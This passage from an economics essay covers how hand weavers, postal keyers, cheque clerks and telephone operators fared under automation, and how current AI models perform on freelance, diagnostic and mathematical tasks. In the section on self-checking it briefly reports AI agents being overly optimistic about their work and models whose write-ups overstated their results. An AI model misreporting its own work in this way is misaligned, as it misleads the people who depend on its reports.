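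Specialty firms used plenty of machinery, and some built the machines that mass producers needed, so their half of value added was not all produced by hand. Their workers mastered a whole class of work or tools, whereas assembly-line workers repeated one operation on a machine built for it. This versatility let them adapt to unfamiliar orders that their machines could not handle alone.

Such workers seem to have been in demand. In the mid-1890s A. E. Outerbridge wrote in *Engineering Magazine* that firms could build new machines faster than they could train skilled people, which led to a shortage of skilled labour rather than a surplus. But their jobs were not always secure. After the crash of 1893, General Electric's sales fell by 75 per cent and it laid off nearly two-thirds of its workers, though it kept a core of 3,000 despite not having enough work for them.

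Scranton's evidence strongly suggests that mass production did not quickly wipe out varied work. But the workers who did it were valuable because the machines of the day were inflexible, and a machine that could adapt to a new order as easily as a person would remove that advantage.

### The hand-loom weavers

British hand-loom weavers kept working for decades after a machine could do their job, but their pay collapsed. Around 1770 a weaver earned about 70 per cent of a building labourer's wage, according to Allen's *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2017). The automation of spinning then raised the value of weaving, because it made cotton yarn cheap and plentiful and manufacturers needed far more people to weave it. Between 1793 and 1817 weavers earned on average 93 per cent more than they would have at the old ratio, or about a third more than building labourers.

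High pay also made it worthwhile to replace hand weavers. The shuttle on William Horrocks's 1802 power loom crossed the cloth about 35 times a minute on average, while a good hand weaver managed 65. It could still compete because factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day, paid women less than hand weavers earned, and used another new machine to prepare the yarn. Allen calculates that, at the cloth prices of the time, a power loom needed only 33 crossings a minute to undercut the hand loom. If weavers had still earned 70 per cent of a labourer's wage, cloth would have been cheaper and the power loom would have needed about 70 crossings a minute, which inventors did not reach until around 1820.

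Allen's estimates for the cotton industry show how slowly the weavers disappeared:

| Year | Cloth woven by power | Power looms | Hand-loom weavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | None | None | 37,000 |
| 1806 | About 0% | Hundreds | 184,000 |
| 1820 | 10% | About 14,000 | 240,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 100,000 | 227,000 |
| 1835 | 71% | About 109,000 | 188,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 225,000 | 60,000 |
| 1860 | 100% | 400,000 | 10,000 |

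In 1832 power looms wove more than half the cloth, but there were still almost as many hand weavers as in 1820. Their wages had already collapsed in the 1820s, so employment figures alone understated the harm the machine had done them. Most of the job losses came later. By the middle of the century a building labourer earned three to four times as much as a hand weaver.

Crowding helps to explain why weavers' pay fell so far. When many people compete for the same work and have no better options, they have to accept lower rates. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, stress that weavers had few outside options, and say that their real wages began to fall in 1806 and eventually dropped by more than half. Power looms wove almost no cloth in 1806, so they can hardly have caused the first part of the fall. An older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, makes the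 same point about 1813, when 10,000 weavers went on strike while the power loom was "still in its infancy", and also mentions competition from Irish immigrants in the west of Scotland.

Historians disagree about when the decline began, since Allen counts 1813 as part of the weavers' golden age, but they agree about the collapse that followed. Once power looms were cheap to run, a manufacturer had little reason to pay a hand weaver more than it cost to weave the same cloth by machine. Weavers who stayed in the trade had to accept that limit, and more than 200,000 of them still shared the work.

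Low wages kept some hand looms in use. *The Industrial Revolution* reports that wages for certain goods were so low that machinery did not pay. But power-loom cloth could win an order even when it cost slightly more, because a factory could deliver on time. A manufacturer who sent yarn out to cottages could not predict to within two or three weeks when all the cloth would come back.

Some hand weavers also kept their work longer because early power looms could handle only coarse cloth. As late as 1840, people doubted that machines would ever weave certain fabrics. Engineers gradually adapted the looms to finer cloth, and by 1860 power looms wove nearly all of Britain's cotton. Middle-class hobbyists later took up hand looms.

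Building labourers' wages rose steadily over the same period, so a weaver's children could earn more in another trade. But *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* quotes a judgement by Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth that, by many estimates, labourers' wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity. After broad automation, the children of displaced workers might have no better-paid trade to enter, unless customers wanted a person to do the work.

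Hand weaving lasted longer in Ulster than in Britain because wages were low. Power looms needed only minor changes to weave linen, but in the 1840s Irish manufacturers still used hand weavers, who cost about a shilling a day. The Famine then killed or drove away so many people that wages rose in the 1850s, and manufacturers began to install power looms. Allen treats this as a natural experiment, because Ulster had the same access to the machines as Britain and differed mainly in its wages. As in Restrepo's account, the weavers kept their jobs only while they cost less than the machines. The switch was gradual even after wages rose, because engineers still had to adjust the looms to make them profitable for every kind of linen.

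## Case studies of exception handling in offices

When offices automated their paperwork, they usually kept some clerks for the items their machines could not handle. The amount of work left for those clerks depends on three numbers:

human work = volume × exception rate × time per exception.

Volume is the number of cases that arrive, including those a machine can finish. A 1995 American forecast shows how the numbers combine. The Postal Service expected its ordinary scanners to fail on about 31 billion letters a year. A slower, more thorough computer would read about a quarter of these, leaving 23 billion for people to read at about 750 an hour. GAO's *Postal Service* (1995), a report by Congress's auditors, estimated that this would take at least 17,000 workers.

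Because the three numbers multiply, the number of clerks is a poor measure of how well the machines work. If a machine's exception rate halves while the volume doubles, the office needs as many clerks as before. Clerks can also lose most of their work without any improvement in the machines, if customers stop sending the items the office processes.

### Addresses that machines could not read

American sorting machines direct letters by barcode. A scanner reads the address and the equipment prints the matching barcode. If the scanner fails, a slower computer tries to read the address. If that also fails, the sorting plant sends a picture of the address to a remote encoding centre, where a worker called a keyer types in enough of the address for the machine to print the barcode.

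The first centre opened in Salt Lake City in 1994. Within three years there were 55, and their staff keyed 19 billion images in 1997, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016). The Postal Record (2022), a letter carriers' union magazine, reports that the centres once employed about 32,000 keyers. Only the Salt Lake City centre remains. In April 2024 it had just over 730 employees and received about 2.3 million images a day, according to USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone*.

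| Year | Centres | Images a year | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 55 | 19 billion | About 32,000 at one time in the programme's early years |
| 2015 | 1 | 2 billion | Over 1,600 |
| 2022 | 1 | About 1.1 billion | About 870 |
| 2024 | 1 | About 0.84 billion | Over 730 |

The last two image counts are daily averages multiplied by 365, since the centre never closes. News reports in 2025 still used the April 2024 staffing figure. The centre's operations manager told CBS News, in an interview quoted in Postal Times' *Inside secretive USPS facility where workers sit in silence*, that it was by then handling about one billion pieces a year, at about 900 an hour for each keyer. That would take roughly 620 full-time workers, so the staff had probably not shrunk much further.

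Time per exception explains little of the decline. In 1994 and 1995 keyers handled between 729 and 756 images an hour, or about one every 4.8 seconds. In 2022 they handled 879, or one every 4.1 seconds. They got slightly faster even though the machines were by then reading the easier mail, as the centre's manager, Barbara Batin, told The Postal Record. One reason may be that the computer often reads part of an address and the keyer only has to finish it.

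Americans also send fewer letters. USPS's *First-Class Mail Volume Since 1926* shows a fall from 99.7 billion pieces in 1997 to 44.4 billion in 2024. If keyers had received as many images per thousand pieces in 2024 as in 1997, they would have had about 8.5 billion images, ten times the actual number. If only the exception rate had fallen, they would have had about 1.9 billion. The fall in the exception rate therefore reduced the number of images much more than the fall in volume did. The comparison probably understates the difference, because the 2024 images include many parcels.

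The exception rate could have fallen because computers got better at reading handwriting or because less of the mail was handwritten. The address-reading computers read 2 per cent of handwritten addresses in 1995, according to an article in Mailing Systems Technology by Brian Tanton, an executive at Lockheed Martin, the contractor for the computers. New software raised this to 23 per cent after its national introduction in 1997, to 52 per cent in 1998 and eventually to 89 per cent. A postal manager gave a similar figure of 53 per cent in 1999, according to Mayer's *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals*. Mayer dates the 2 per cent to 1997 instead of 1995, which fits Tanton's account if little changed until the new software arrived.

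When the computer could read 2 per cent of the hand-addressed letters that reached it, 98 of every 100 went on to a keyer. Once it could read 89 per cent, 11 of every 100 did, so better software cut the keyers' work on a given number of these letters to about a ninth.

The number of hand-addressed letters is harder to trace, but holiday cards give a rough idea. Americans sent 2.9 billion in 2002 and 1.4 billion about twelve years later, according to TIME's *See the 1 Number That Shows the Decline in America's Holiday Spirit*. If all hand-addressed mail fell by half, that would have halved the keyers' work on it, a much smaller reduction than the software caused.

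Handwritten mail also did not decline faster than other mail. Axios' *Bring back handwritten letters* (2025), citing the Postal Service's inspector general (USPS OIG), reports that correspondence, which is mainly greeting cards and personal letters, fell by 34 per cent between 2008 and 2023. First-Class Mail as a whole fell by 50 per cent over the same years, according to USPS OIG, largely because bills and payments moved online. Cards and letters therefore became a larger share of the remaining mail, so better machines must account for most of the fall in the exception rate.

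### Why one centre is still open

The Postal Service had a strong reason to automate address reading, because a single program could process billions of letters. USPS's *Remote Computer Reading* (1991) put the program's development cost at $29.3 million. Managers expected it to save $100 million a year in labour even if it read only a quarter of the letters the scanners had rejected.

Later improvements cost more. In 1999 the Postal Service signed a contract worth up to $153.8 million for equipment and software to raise the read rate for handwriting from about 53 per cent to 80 per cent. The contract could still pay for itself, because keying 19 billion images cost more than $500 million a year at GAO's 1995 figure of about 2.8 cents an image.

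The remaining savings are far smaller. Keying one billion images would cost about $28 million a year at the 1995 rate. A new contract as large as the one in 1999 would take more than five years to pay for itself, even if it eliminated every exception. Keyers may therefore still have jobs partly because so little of their work is left to automate.

Managers also gave the centres new kinds of exceptions to handle as the old ones ran out. In 2002 the Postal Service began to move the keying of large envelopes there and planned to add parcels, according to its *Remote Encoding Centers*. In 2015 the machines could read 99 per cent of letters but only about 80 per cent of parcels. Keyers now also process customs declarations and have tagged images for use in artificial intelligence.

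Some addresses would confuse any reader. One keyer received an envelope for "the yellow house across from the gas station and next to the drugstore". The envelope had a postcode, so the keyer sent it to the local post office, hoping someone there would know the house. Other senders leave out the street or write the lines in the wrong order.

Representatives of Canada's postal service visited an American centre but chose standardisation instead, requiring customers to print their addresses. Batin doubts that the American service will do the same, and thinks customers appreciate something handwritten, such as a letter from a grandmother who may not be alive in a couple of years. This preference for human work concerns who wrote the letter, and a grandchild is unlikely to care whether a person or a computer read the envelope.

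Forecasts of how long the Postal Service would need keyers were wrong in both directions. In 1991 managers thought computers would eventually make keyers unnecessary. By 1995 managers had dropped the planned phase-out and intended to open up to 75 centres. In 1999 they were closing centres faster than staff were leaving. The Salt Lake City centre was supposed to run for ten years and has run for more than thirty. Keying still looks like a transitional niche, because the Postal Service employs keyers only for addresses its machines cannot read.

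### Cheques that needed a clerk

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002), in *Upstairs, Downstairs*, studied clerks at one of the 20 largest American banks, which the paper calls Cabot Bank. These clerks took minutes instead of seconds to handle an exception. About 3 per cent of the bank's cheques needed individual attention, because the customer had too little money in the account, had asked the bank to stop the payment, or had written a cheque so large that a clerk had to verify the signature.

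Until the mid-1990s each clerk dealt with one type of exception. A clerk who verified signatures found the customer's card in a file, compared the two signatures and filled in a form if they differed. The cheque might then pass through three or four levels before it reached someone who could decide what to do. The work needed little skill, and one manager said that people "checked their brains at the door". Every year 30 per cent of the staff left.

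This arrangement worked badly when one customer caused several exceptions. Someone short of cash might write several cheques and then ask the bank to stop them. A single cheque could go to three clerks, one for the overdraft, one for the stopped payment and one for the signature. Each had to find the same piece of paper in a large box, and the bank might charge the customer twice.

Managers asked the clerks how to improve the work, and the clerks suggested dividing it by customer instead of by type of exception. After 80 hours of training, each clerk could handle everything that went wrong with a given account. The bank made this change before it introduced digital images of cheques, which let clerks call up any cheque on a screen.

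The paper's staffing figures are for a fixed load of 65,000 exceptions a day, so changes in volume and the exception rate do not affect them. The bank needed 650 clerks before it reorganised the division of work, 530 afterwards, at the end of 1995, and 470 a year later, once clerks had the images. If clerks worked eight hours a day, the average time per exception fell from 4.8 minutes to 3.9 and then to 3.5. The reorganisation therefore saved twice as much labour as the images, although managers might not have reorganised without the prospect of the images.

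The bank laid off no clerks, because so many were leaving anyway. But it cut 180 positions, almost all previously held by people without a college education, and began to recruit college graduates for the broader jobs.

Average pay appears to have risen from $10.64 an hour to $13.50. The journal paper gives both figures in 1998 dollars, which makes the increase 27 per cent after inflation. It dates the lower figure to 1993 in the text and 1994 in a table. The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a shorter account by the same authors, dates it to 1988. If the figures were unadjusted, inflation since 1988 could explain the whole increase.

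The $10.64 average covers only the lower-level clerks, who made up 80 per cent of the department in 1993, while the $13.50 average covers everyone in the department in 1998. The true increase was therefore probably smaller than 27 per cent. Average pay almost certainly did rise, because otherwise the other 20 per cent would have had to average about $25 an hour in 1993, more than twice what the lower-level clerks earned. Some of the increase also came from hiring graduates, so it does not show how much any particular clerk's pay rose.

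Of the three measures of whether labour stays valuable, hourly pay rose, but employment and the clerks' total earnings from this work fell. Multiplying staff by hourly pay gives total earnings of about $6,900 an hour before the changes and $6,300 after them, for the same number of exceptions. The first figure is probably too low, for the reason just given, so total earnings probably fell by more than this.

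### More cheques, then far fewer

On the floor below, a different department processed the ordinary cheques. In 1988 one person removed the staples, typed in the amount of each cheque and made sure a customer's deposit added up. By 1999 software could read the amount on 57 per cent of cheques, and the bank had split the remaining work into separate jobs. Keyers typed in the amounts the software could not read, and others prepared the cheques or balanced the deposits.

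The number of workers per million cheques a day fell from 67 in 1988 to 53 in 1998. But the bank had bought other banks, and its volume had grown from 1 million cheques a day to 2.8 million, so the number of people it employed in these jobs rose from 67 to about 148.

The number of American cheques later fell, from more than 40 billion in 2000 to about 11 billion in 2021, as people switched to cards and electronic transfers, according to the Federal Reserve's payments studies. Autor and colleagues had cited a Federal Reserve forecast that the number would rise by 1 per cent a year for 15 years. If a bank's cheque volume had fallen by the same proportion as the national total and nothing else had changed, it would have needed fewer than 130 clerks to handle the exceptions that once occupied 470.

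Card payments also prevent some of these exceptions. The bank's computer can check the balance before the sale goes through and refuse the card if the customer has too little money. Nobody has to compare a signature with one in a file. Cards brought new exceptions, such as disputed charges and stolen card numbers, and some clerks may have moved to handling those. But their experience with cheques did not protect them once customers stopped writing cheques.

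### Telephone operators

In early telephone exchanges, an operator handled every call, asking whom the caller wanted and plugging a cord into the right socket. Almon Strowger, an American undertaker, patented an automatic switch in 1891. Yet AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, began to replace its operators in earnest only around 1920 and did not close its last manual exchange until 1978.

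*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (2024), by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, explains why AT&T was slow to replace its telephone operators. The company had built its whole system around them, so it could not simply swap in machines. Customers needed dial telephones and numbers that a switch could use, and AT&T had to adapt other parts of its business, such as billing. Automatic switching was also profitable only in large markets at first. Big cities could spread the cost over more calls, and their manual exchanges were harder to run because so many pairs of customers might want to talk. Small towns kept their operators longer, much as an insurer leaves its rarest claims to people.

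Automatic switching also shifted some of the operator's work to the caller. An operator could help a caller who gave a name instead of a number or spoke unclearly. The switch needed exactly the right digits, so callers had to look up the number and dial it themselves. Because callers did this work, AT&T did not need a machine that could understand speech. Operators still handled calls that the automatic switches could not, such as long-distance ones, until the company began automating many of those too in the 1950s.

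Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T automated more than half of the American telephone network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that automated at different times. Operating a switchboard had been one of the most common jobs for young women, and automation eliminated most of these jobs. Young women who entered the labour market afterwards were still about as likely to have work as before, because office and service jobs grew.

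Women who were already operators fared worse. Ten years later, they were more likely than operators in other cities to be in a lower-paid job or to have stopped working. Younger women could choose a different job from the start, while experienced operators had skills that few other employers wanted. The recovery also depended on other work that machines could not do, as it did for the children of the hand-loom weavers.

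### How the exceptions shrank

The main cause of the decline differed from case to case, and the difference affects which workers were at risk.

| Work | Volume | Exception rate | Time per exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading US addresses, 1997–2024 | Fell by about 55% | Fell by about 90% | Fell by about 15% |
| Handling Cabot's cheque exceptions, 1994–1996 | Fixed for comparison | Fixed for comparison | Fell by about 28% |
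| Handling US cheques, 2000–2021 | Fell by about three-quarters | Not known | Not known |
| Connecting local telephone calls, 1920–1978 | Rose | Fell from 100% to almost zero | Not known |

Better machines were the main reason the keyers' work declined. The machines took over the easy addresses first, so the decline was gradual and the remaining keyers handled the harder ones. Clerks in this position can get some warning of further decline by watching the exception rate. Their work may also last longer than expected, because each improvement leaves less money for the next one to save.

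Standardised inputs did more for the telephone companies and also helped the banks, which from the 1950s printed account numbers on cheques in magnetic ink that a simple machine could read. As with the shoe factory's standard lasts, the machine never has to match the worker's skill, so the main obstacle is whether customers will accept the change. Callers learned to dial and Canadians were told to print, but the American Postal Service has not been willing to ask older customers to print.

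Cheque clerks were vulnerable to the replacement of the whole system because their work depended on customers continuing to write cheques. Their jobs looked secure by the usual signs in 1998. Their pay had risen, they used more judgement than before, and they handled problems that the software could not. Whether exception work will last therefore depends not only on whether a machine could do it, but also on whether the exceptions would still arise if a company redesigned the service from scratch.

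Growing volume can keep exception handling going for a long time, as it did in Cabot's deposit department. Similarly, the remote staff who help driverless cars out of trouble could become more numerous even as the cars improve, but only while the number of journeys rises faster than the need for help per journey falls. If the exception rate reaches zero, the work disappears however much volume grows.

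## Tests of current AI on unusual cases

The Postal Service had to pay for new software each time it wanted its computers to read more addresses. A firm that uses a general-purpose AI model can give it an unfamiliar case and see how it does. Recent tests show that these models still fail at much office work, but their failures are hard to predict from how unusual a case is.

### Freelance projects

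*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much paid freelance work AI agents can finish by themselves. It uses 240 projects, mostly samples of past work bought from freelancers. Each project includes a client's brief, the files the freelancer started with and the finished work. The projects range from architecture and product design to animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

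The agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver finished work. Three people compare it with the professional's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The score is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

Mazeika and colleagues found about 40 of the index's projects by searching separately for uncommon kinds of freelance work. They left out jobs that involve dealing with the client, working in a team or doing physical labour, so even a perfect score would not mean that AI could do all freelance work.

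| Date | Best agent | Projects done to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July score comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the November score from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. *Claude Fable 5.2* also gives scores of about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The exception rate on these projects therefore fell from 97.5 to 58.7 per cent in 13 months, with about two-thirds of the fall after July.

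The best score on the index was 4.2 per cent in June 2026, and a month later it had almost quadrupled. In June, Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, who helps run the index, did not expect agents to improve quickly, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 in *AI Agent表現不如預期* (2026). Sehwag thought the bottleneck was reliability, because agents could do parts of a project but seldom the whole of it.

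Many of the early failures had little to do with how unusual the project was. In the first round, evaluators found poor quality in 46 per cent of the agents' work, missing parts in 36 per cent and corrupted files in about 18 per cent. Some videos ran for 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes, and a house sometimes changed appearance from one picture to the next.

By July the faults were subtler. The Center for AI Safety describes three projects in which even Fable 5's work was not good enough for a client. In one, the model had to redesign an engagement ring around a stone of a different shape, and it made the prongs crude and rounded. The others were an animated advertisement for a tree-care company and a floor plan with pictures of a redesigned bathroom. Anthropic's table gives only an overall score for Fable 5.2, so these examples are still a useful guide to what AI fails at,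 though it may now be able to do some of them.

Project length does not predict failure either. The agents did about as well on projects that had taken a professional many hours as on short ones, and perhaps slightly better. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours. But they could not transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game by playing it, both of which a skilled person can do quickly.

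Agents must also be cheap enough to be worth using. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If every attempt had used the full budget, each success would have cost about $950, compared with $633 for the average project done by a person. At Fable 5.2's success rate, each success would cost about $360 on the same budget. Neither estimate for the agents includes the cost of checking which attempts succeeded.

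Agents also fall short on everyday office work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met about two-thirds of the requirements on average. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in a later round, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Work that meets two-thirds of the requirements can save an employee a lot of time, but the employee still has to notice what is missing and supply it.

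### Easy questions with occasional wrong answers

If unusual cases were AI's main problem, it should be almost perfect on simple questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 544 questions that most people find easy. One requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of an image that have no steam rising from them. Another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

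The Google researchers started with questions that at least one of five AI models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore concentrates on AI's weak spots, and its scores do not measure how often models fail at simple questions in general. The questions come in families of four close variants, so that a model cannot do well by getting only one version right.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average fell to 86 per cent. The weakest model tested scored 19 per cent.

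Random errors would explain some of the drop. A model that errs at random 3 per cent of the time will get four answers in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time. The actual figure is not much lower, and each of the five best models got at least one answer right in every family. Many of the errors therefore look like lapses on tasks the models can usually do.

Lapses make it hard for a firm to divide work between people and machines. The Postal Service could send human keyers the addresses its computers could not read. But if a system misreads 3 in every 100 forms at random, there is no particular kind of form to send to a specialist. The firm must tolerate the errors, check every form or find some other sign that an answer is wrong.

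About 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. *StateSight* (2026), which tested models and 30 adults on spatial puzzles, also found that the models' most common mistake was misreading the picture, followed by faulty reasoning. Such misreadings would affect office work that depends on drawings, scanned forms or photographs of damage.

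Neither weakness looks permanent. Fable 5.2 scored 73 per cent on a chart-reading test on which Fable 5.1 had scored 45 per cent. The gap between people and AI on everyday reasoning in text may already have closed. The SimpleBench website now crosses out its earlier claim that people did better than every model on the test, a set of over 200 trick questions and common-sense puzzles. The test's human score of 84 per cent came from only nine people, so it is not very precise.

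### New mathematics and difficult diagnoses

Open mathematics problems are about as unusual as work can be, because there are no published solutions for a model to learn from. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics.

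Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model made progress on roughly 9 per cent of them. That rate is very useful in mathematics, because a checker can throw out the failed proofs and each valid one is a permanent result. An insurer could not use a system that settled 9 per cent of claims correctly and gave no sign of which ones.

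The successes extend beyond mathematics. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

AI also does well at diagnosing unusual cases from written records. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft tested doctors and AI systems on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each began with a short description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, which used OpenAI's o3 model, was right about 80 per cent of the time, or 86 per cent with a larger budget for tests. The 21 experienced British and American doctors averaged 20 per cent.

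The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because they were generalists facing cases that a hospital would normally send to specialists, and they could not consult colleagues or textbooks. Every patient also had a disease worth writing up in a journal, so the test does not measure how often the AI would suspect a rare disease in someone with a common illness such as a cold.

Zhao and colleagues tested an AI system on rare diseases in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (2025). In 109 cases with both symptoms and genetic data, the system's first suggestion was correct 71 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for Exomiser, a widely used program that ranks genes by how likely they are to explain a patient's symptoms. Rarity can be a bigger handicap for a person than for a machine, because a doctor may see a particular rare disease once in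 a career, if ever, while a model can draw on published descriptions of it.

AI did much worse when Epoch AI asked it to invent a way of training AI models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch asked two models to match a recent human method that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

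GPT-5.6 Sol can do a good deal of AI research when the task does not require a new method. According to The Decoder, it carried out the later stages of a smaller model's training by itself from a rather vague prompt. Epoch's test shows that success on hundreds of open problems in mathematics does not necessarily carry over to another kind of original work. The test involved only one invention, so it cannot show that AI is bad at inventing in general.

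### Rare, hard and hard to check

Rare cases, hard cases and cases where the result is hard to check are different, though people often treat them as one group. Rare cases can be simple, as some unusual insurance claims are. A hard case is one that most competent people fail at, however often it comes up. The results of some tasks are hard to check even if they were easy to produce.

| Work | Rare? | Hard for people? | Easy to check? | What AI achieved |
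|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting mugs and similar questions | No | No | Yes | 96–98% on one try, 86% when it had to be right every time |
| Open mathematics problems | Yes | Yes | Yes, with computer-checkable proofs | Solutions or progress on about 9% |
| Diagnosing journal cases | Yes | Yes | In the test, yes; with a real patient, often not | About 80%, against 20% for generalist doctors |
| Inventing a training method | Yes | Yes | Yes, but each experiment costs money | 2–15% of the human method's gain |
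| Redesigning a client's ring | Each order differs | Not for a jeweller | Only by someone who can inspect the 3D model | Not good enough in July 2026 |

In these tests AI handled some rare cases and some very hard ones well. It seems to do better when answers are easy to check, because developers can train a model on tasks that a computer can grade and users can discard bad answers. Hong and colleagues warn that test makers also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, so AI's scores tend to exaggerate how well it does at the rest of people's work.

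Epoch could measure exactly how well each new training method worked, and the models still did badly, so difficulty in checking results doesn't fully explain their failures. That difficulty also doesn't protect human work by itself. A client who cannot tell good legal advice from bad might choose a cheap machine that gives bad advice. A person keeps the work only if the client trusts that person more, or if somebody has to be held responsible for mistakes.

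### Knowing when to hand a case over

In Garicano's model of a firm, workers pass a problem up when they cannot solve it. An AI system that gives a wrong answer without signalling doubt does not pass the problem up. The amount of work left for people therefore depends on both how often the system fails and how well it detects its own failures.

Suppose an insurer's system settles 970 of 1,000 claims correctly. If it flags exactly the 30 it got wrong, a person handles only those. If it flags 100 claims, including 24 of the 30, the person has more than three times as much work and six errors are missed. If it cannot identify its errors at all, the insurer has to check all 1,000 claims or accept 30 errors. Better self-checking could therefore cut the person's work from 1,000 claims to 30, even if the system settled no more claims correctly.

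Measurements suggest that AI was still poor at this in mid-2026. The Center for AI Safety wanted to replace the Remote Labor Index's human evaluators with an AI judge that opened and inspected the files as a client would. It tuned the judge on older models until the judge accepted about 3 per cent of their work, as the human evaluators had, and then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Work that people accepted | Work that the AI judge accepted |
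|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Clients would have rejected more than half of the work the judge approved. In one bathroom project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D file, and the judge, like the agents it was judging, was weak at operating 3D software.

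The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order. A second AI agent also improved the results by criticising each draft before delivery, since agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work. In Epoch's training experiment, the models' write-ups also overstated what they had achieved. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as better at questioning and verifying its own work.

Checking AI's work may not need much human labour. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes to judge a project, while professionals took an average of 28.9 hours to do one. But the evaluators could compare the AI's work with a professional's version, which a real client would not have. Without one, a reviewer might need nearly as much skill as the person who used to do the work, but far fewer hours.

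Another solution is to let people affected by a decision ask a human to review it. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI examiner that questioned 247 students about their programs in 546 oral exams. Each exam cost at most $1.37 on average, and staff did not check grades before they were recorded. Students could appeal to a teaching assistant, who read the transcript and the code.

The students filed 23 appeals against 461 grades. Of these appeals, 13 came from a single recurring error, which the staff then corrected for everyone affected. Running the system took an assistant about 40 hours over the semester, compared with about 146 hours for a person to conduct the exams. Reviewing the topics also took two to three hours per exercise, regardless of the number of students.

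Students have little reason to appeal a grade that is too high, so the true number of errors could be well above 23. Such work also may not last, because correcting one fault removed the cause of more than half of the appeals.

Some people now earn money by fixing mistakes that AI systems do not catch. Job listings for cleaning up AI output rose by 87 per cent, according to a Guardian report covered in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026). Freelancers complained that clients offered low pay for this work. The work will shrink if AI systems learn to catch their own errors.

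### Customer service

Customer service departments have long separated easy questions from difficult ones, so they were an obvious place to try this arrangement. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a software company that gave them an AI assistant, which suggested replies that the agents could choose whether to use. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average.

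The agents gained most on moderately rare problems. They had little practice with these, but the assistant had learned from enough past conversations to help. It helped less with very common problems, which the agents already knew how to solve, and with very rare ones, for which it had few examples. Newer models depend less on one company's records, so they may be useful for rarer problems.

Klarna, the payments company that had automated the work of about 700 agents, let its AI assistant deal with customers directly. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

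Klarna kept using its AI assistant when it hired people for the conversations that went badly or that customers did not want to have with a machine. Many people took the hiring as a sign that automation had failed, but the assistant took on more of the other conversations, and in late 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia also reversed course. In 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice system. The workers' union said that calls were rising and that managers had to answer phones. The bank apologised in August and said the jobs were not redundant.

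Both companies had overestimated what their systems could do at the time. Their decisions to keep or rehire people are good evidence that the systems were not ready. But they are weak evidence that people will keep doing the work, except where customers want a person even when the system would solve their problem.

### Radiology

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better than they did. Mousa, in *The Algorithm Will See You Now* (2025), reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training positions in 2025. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, about 48 per cent more than in 2015.

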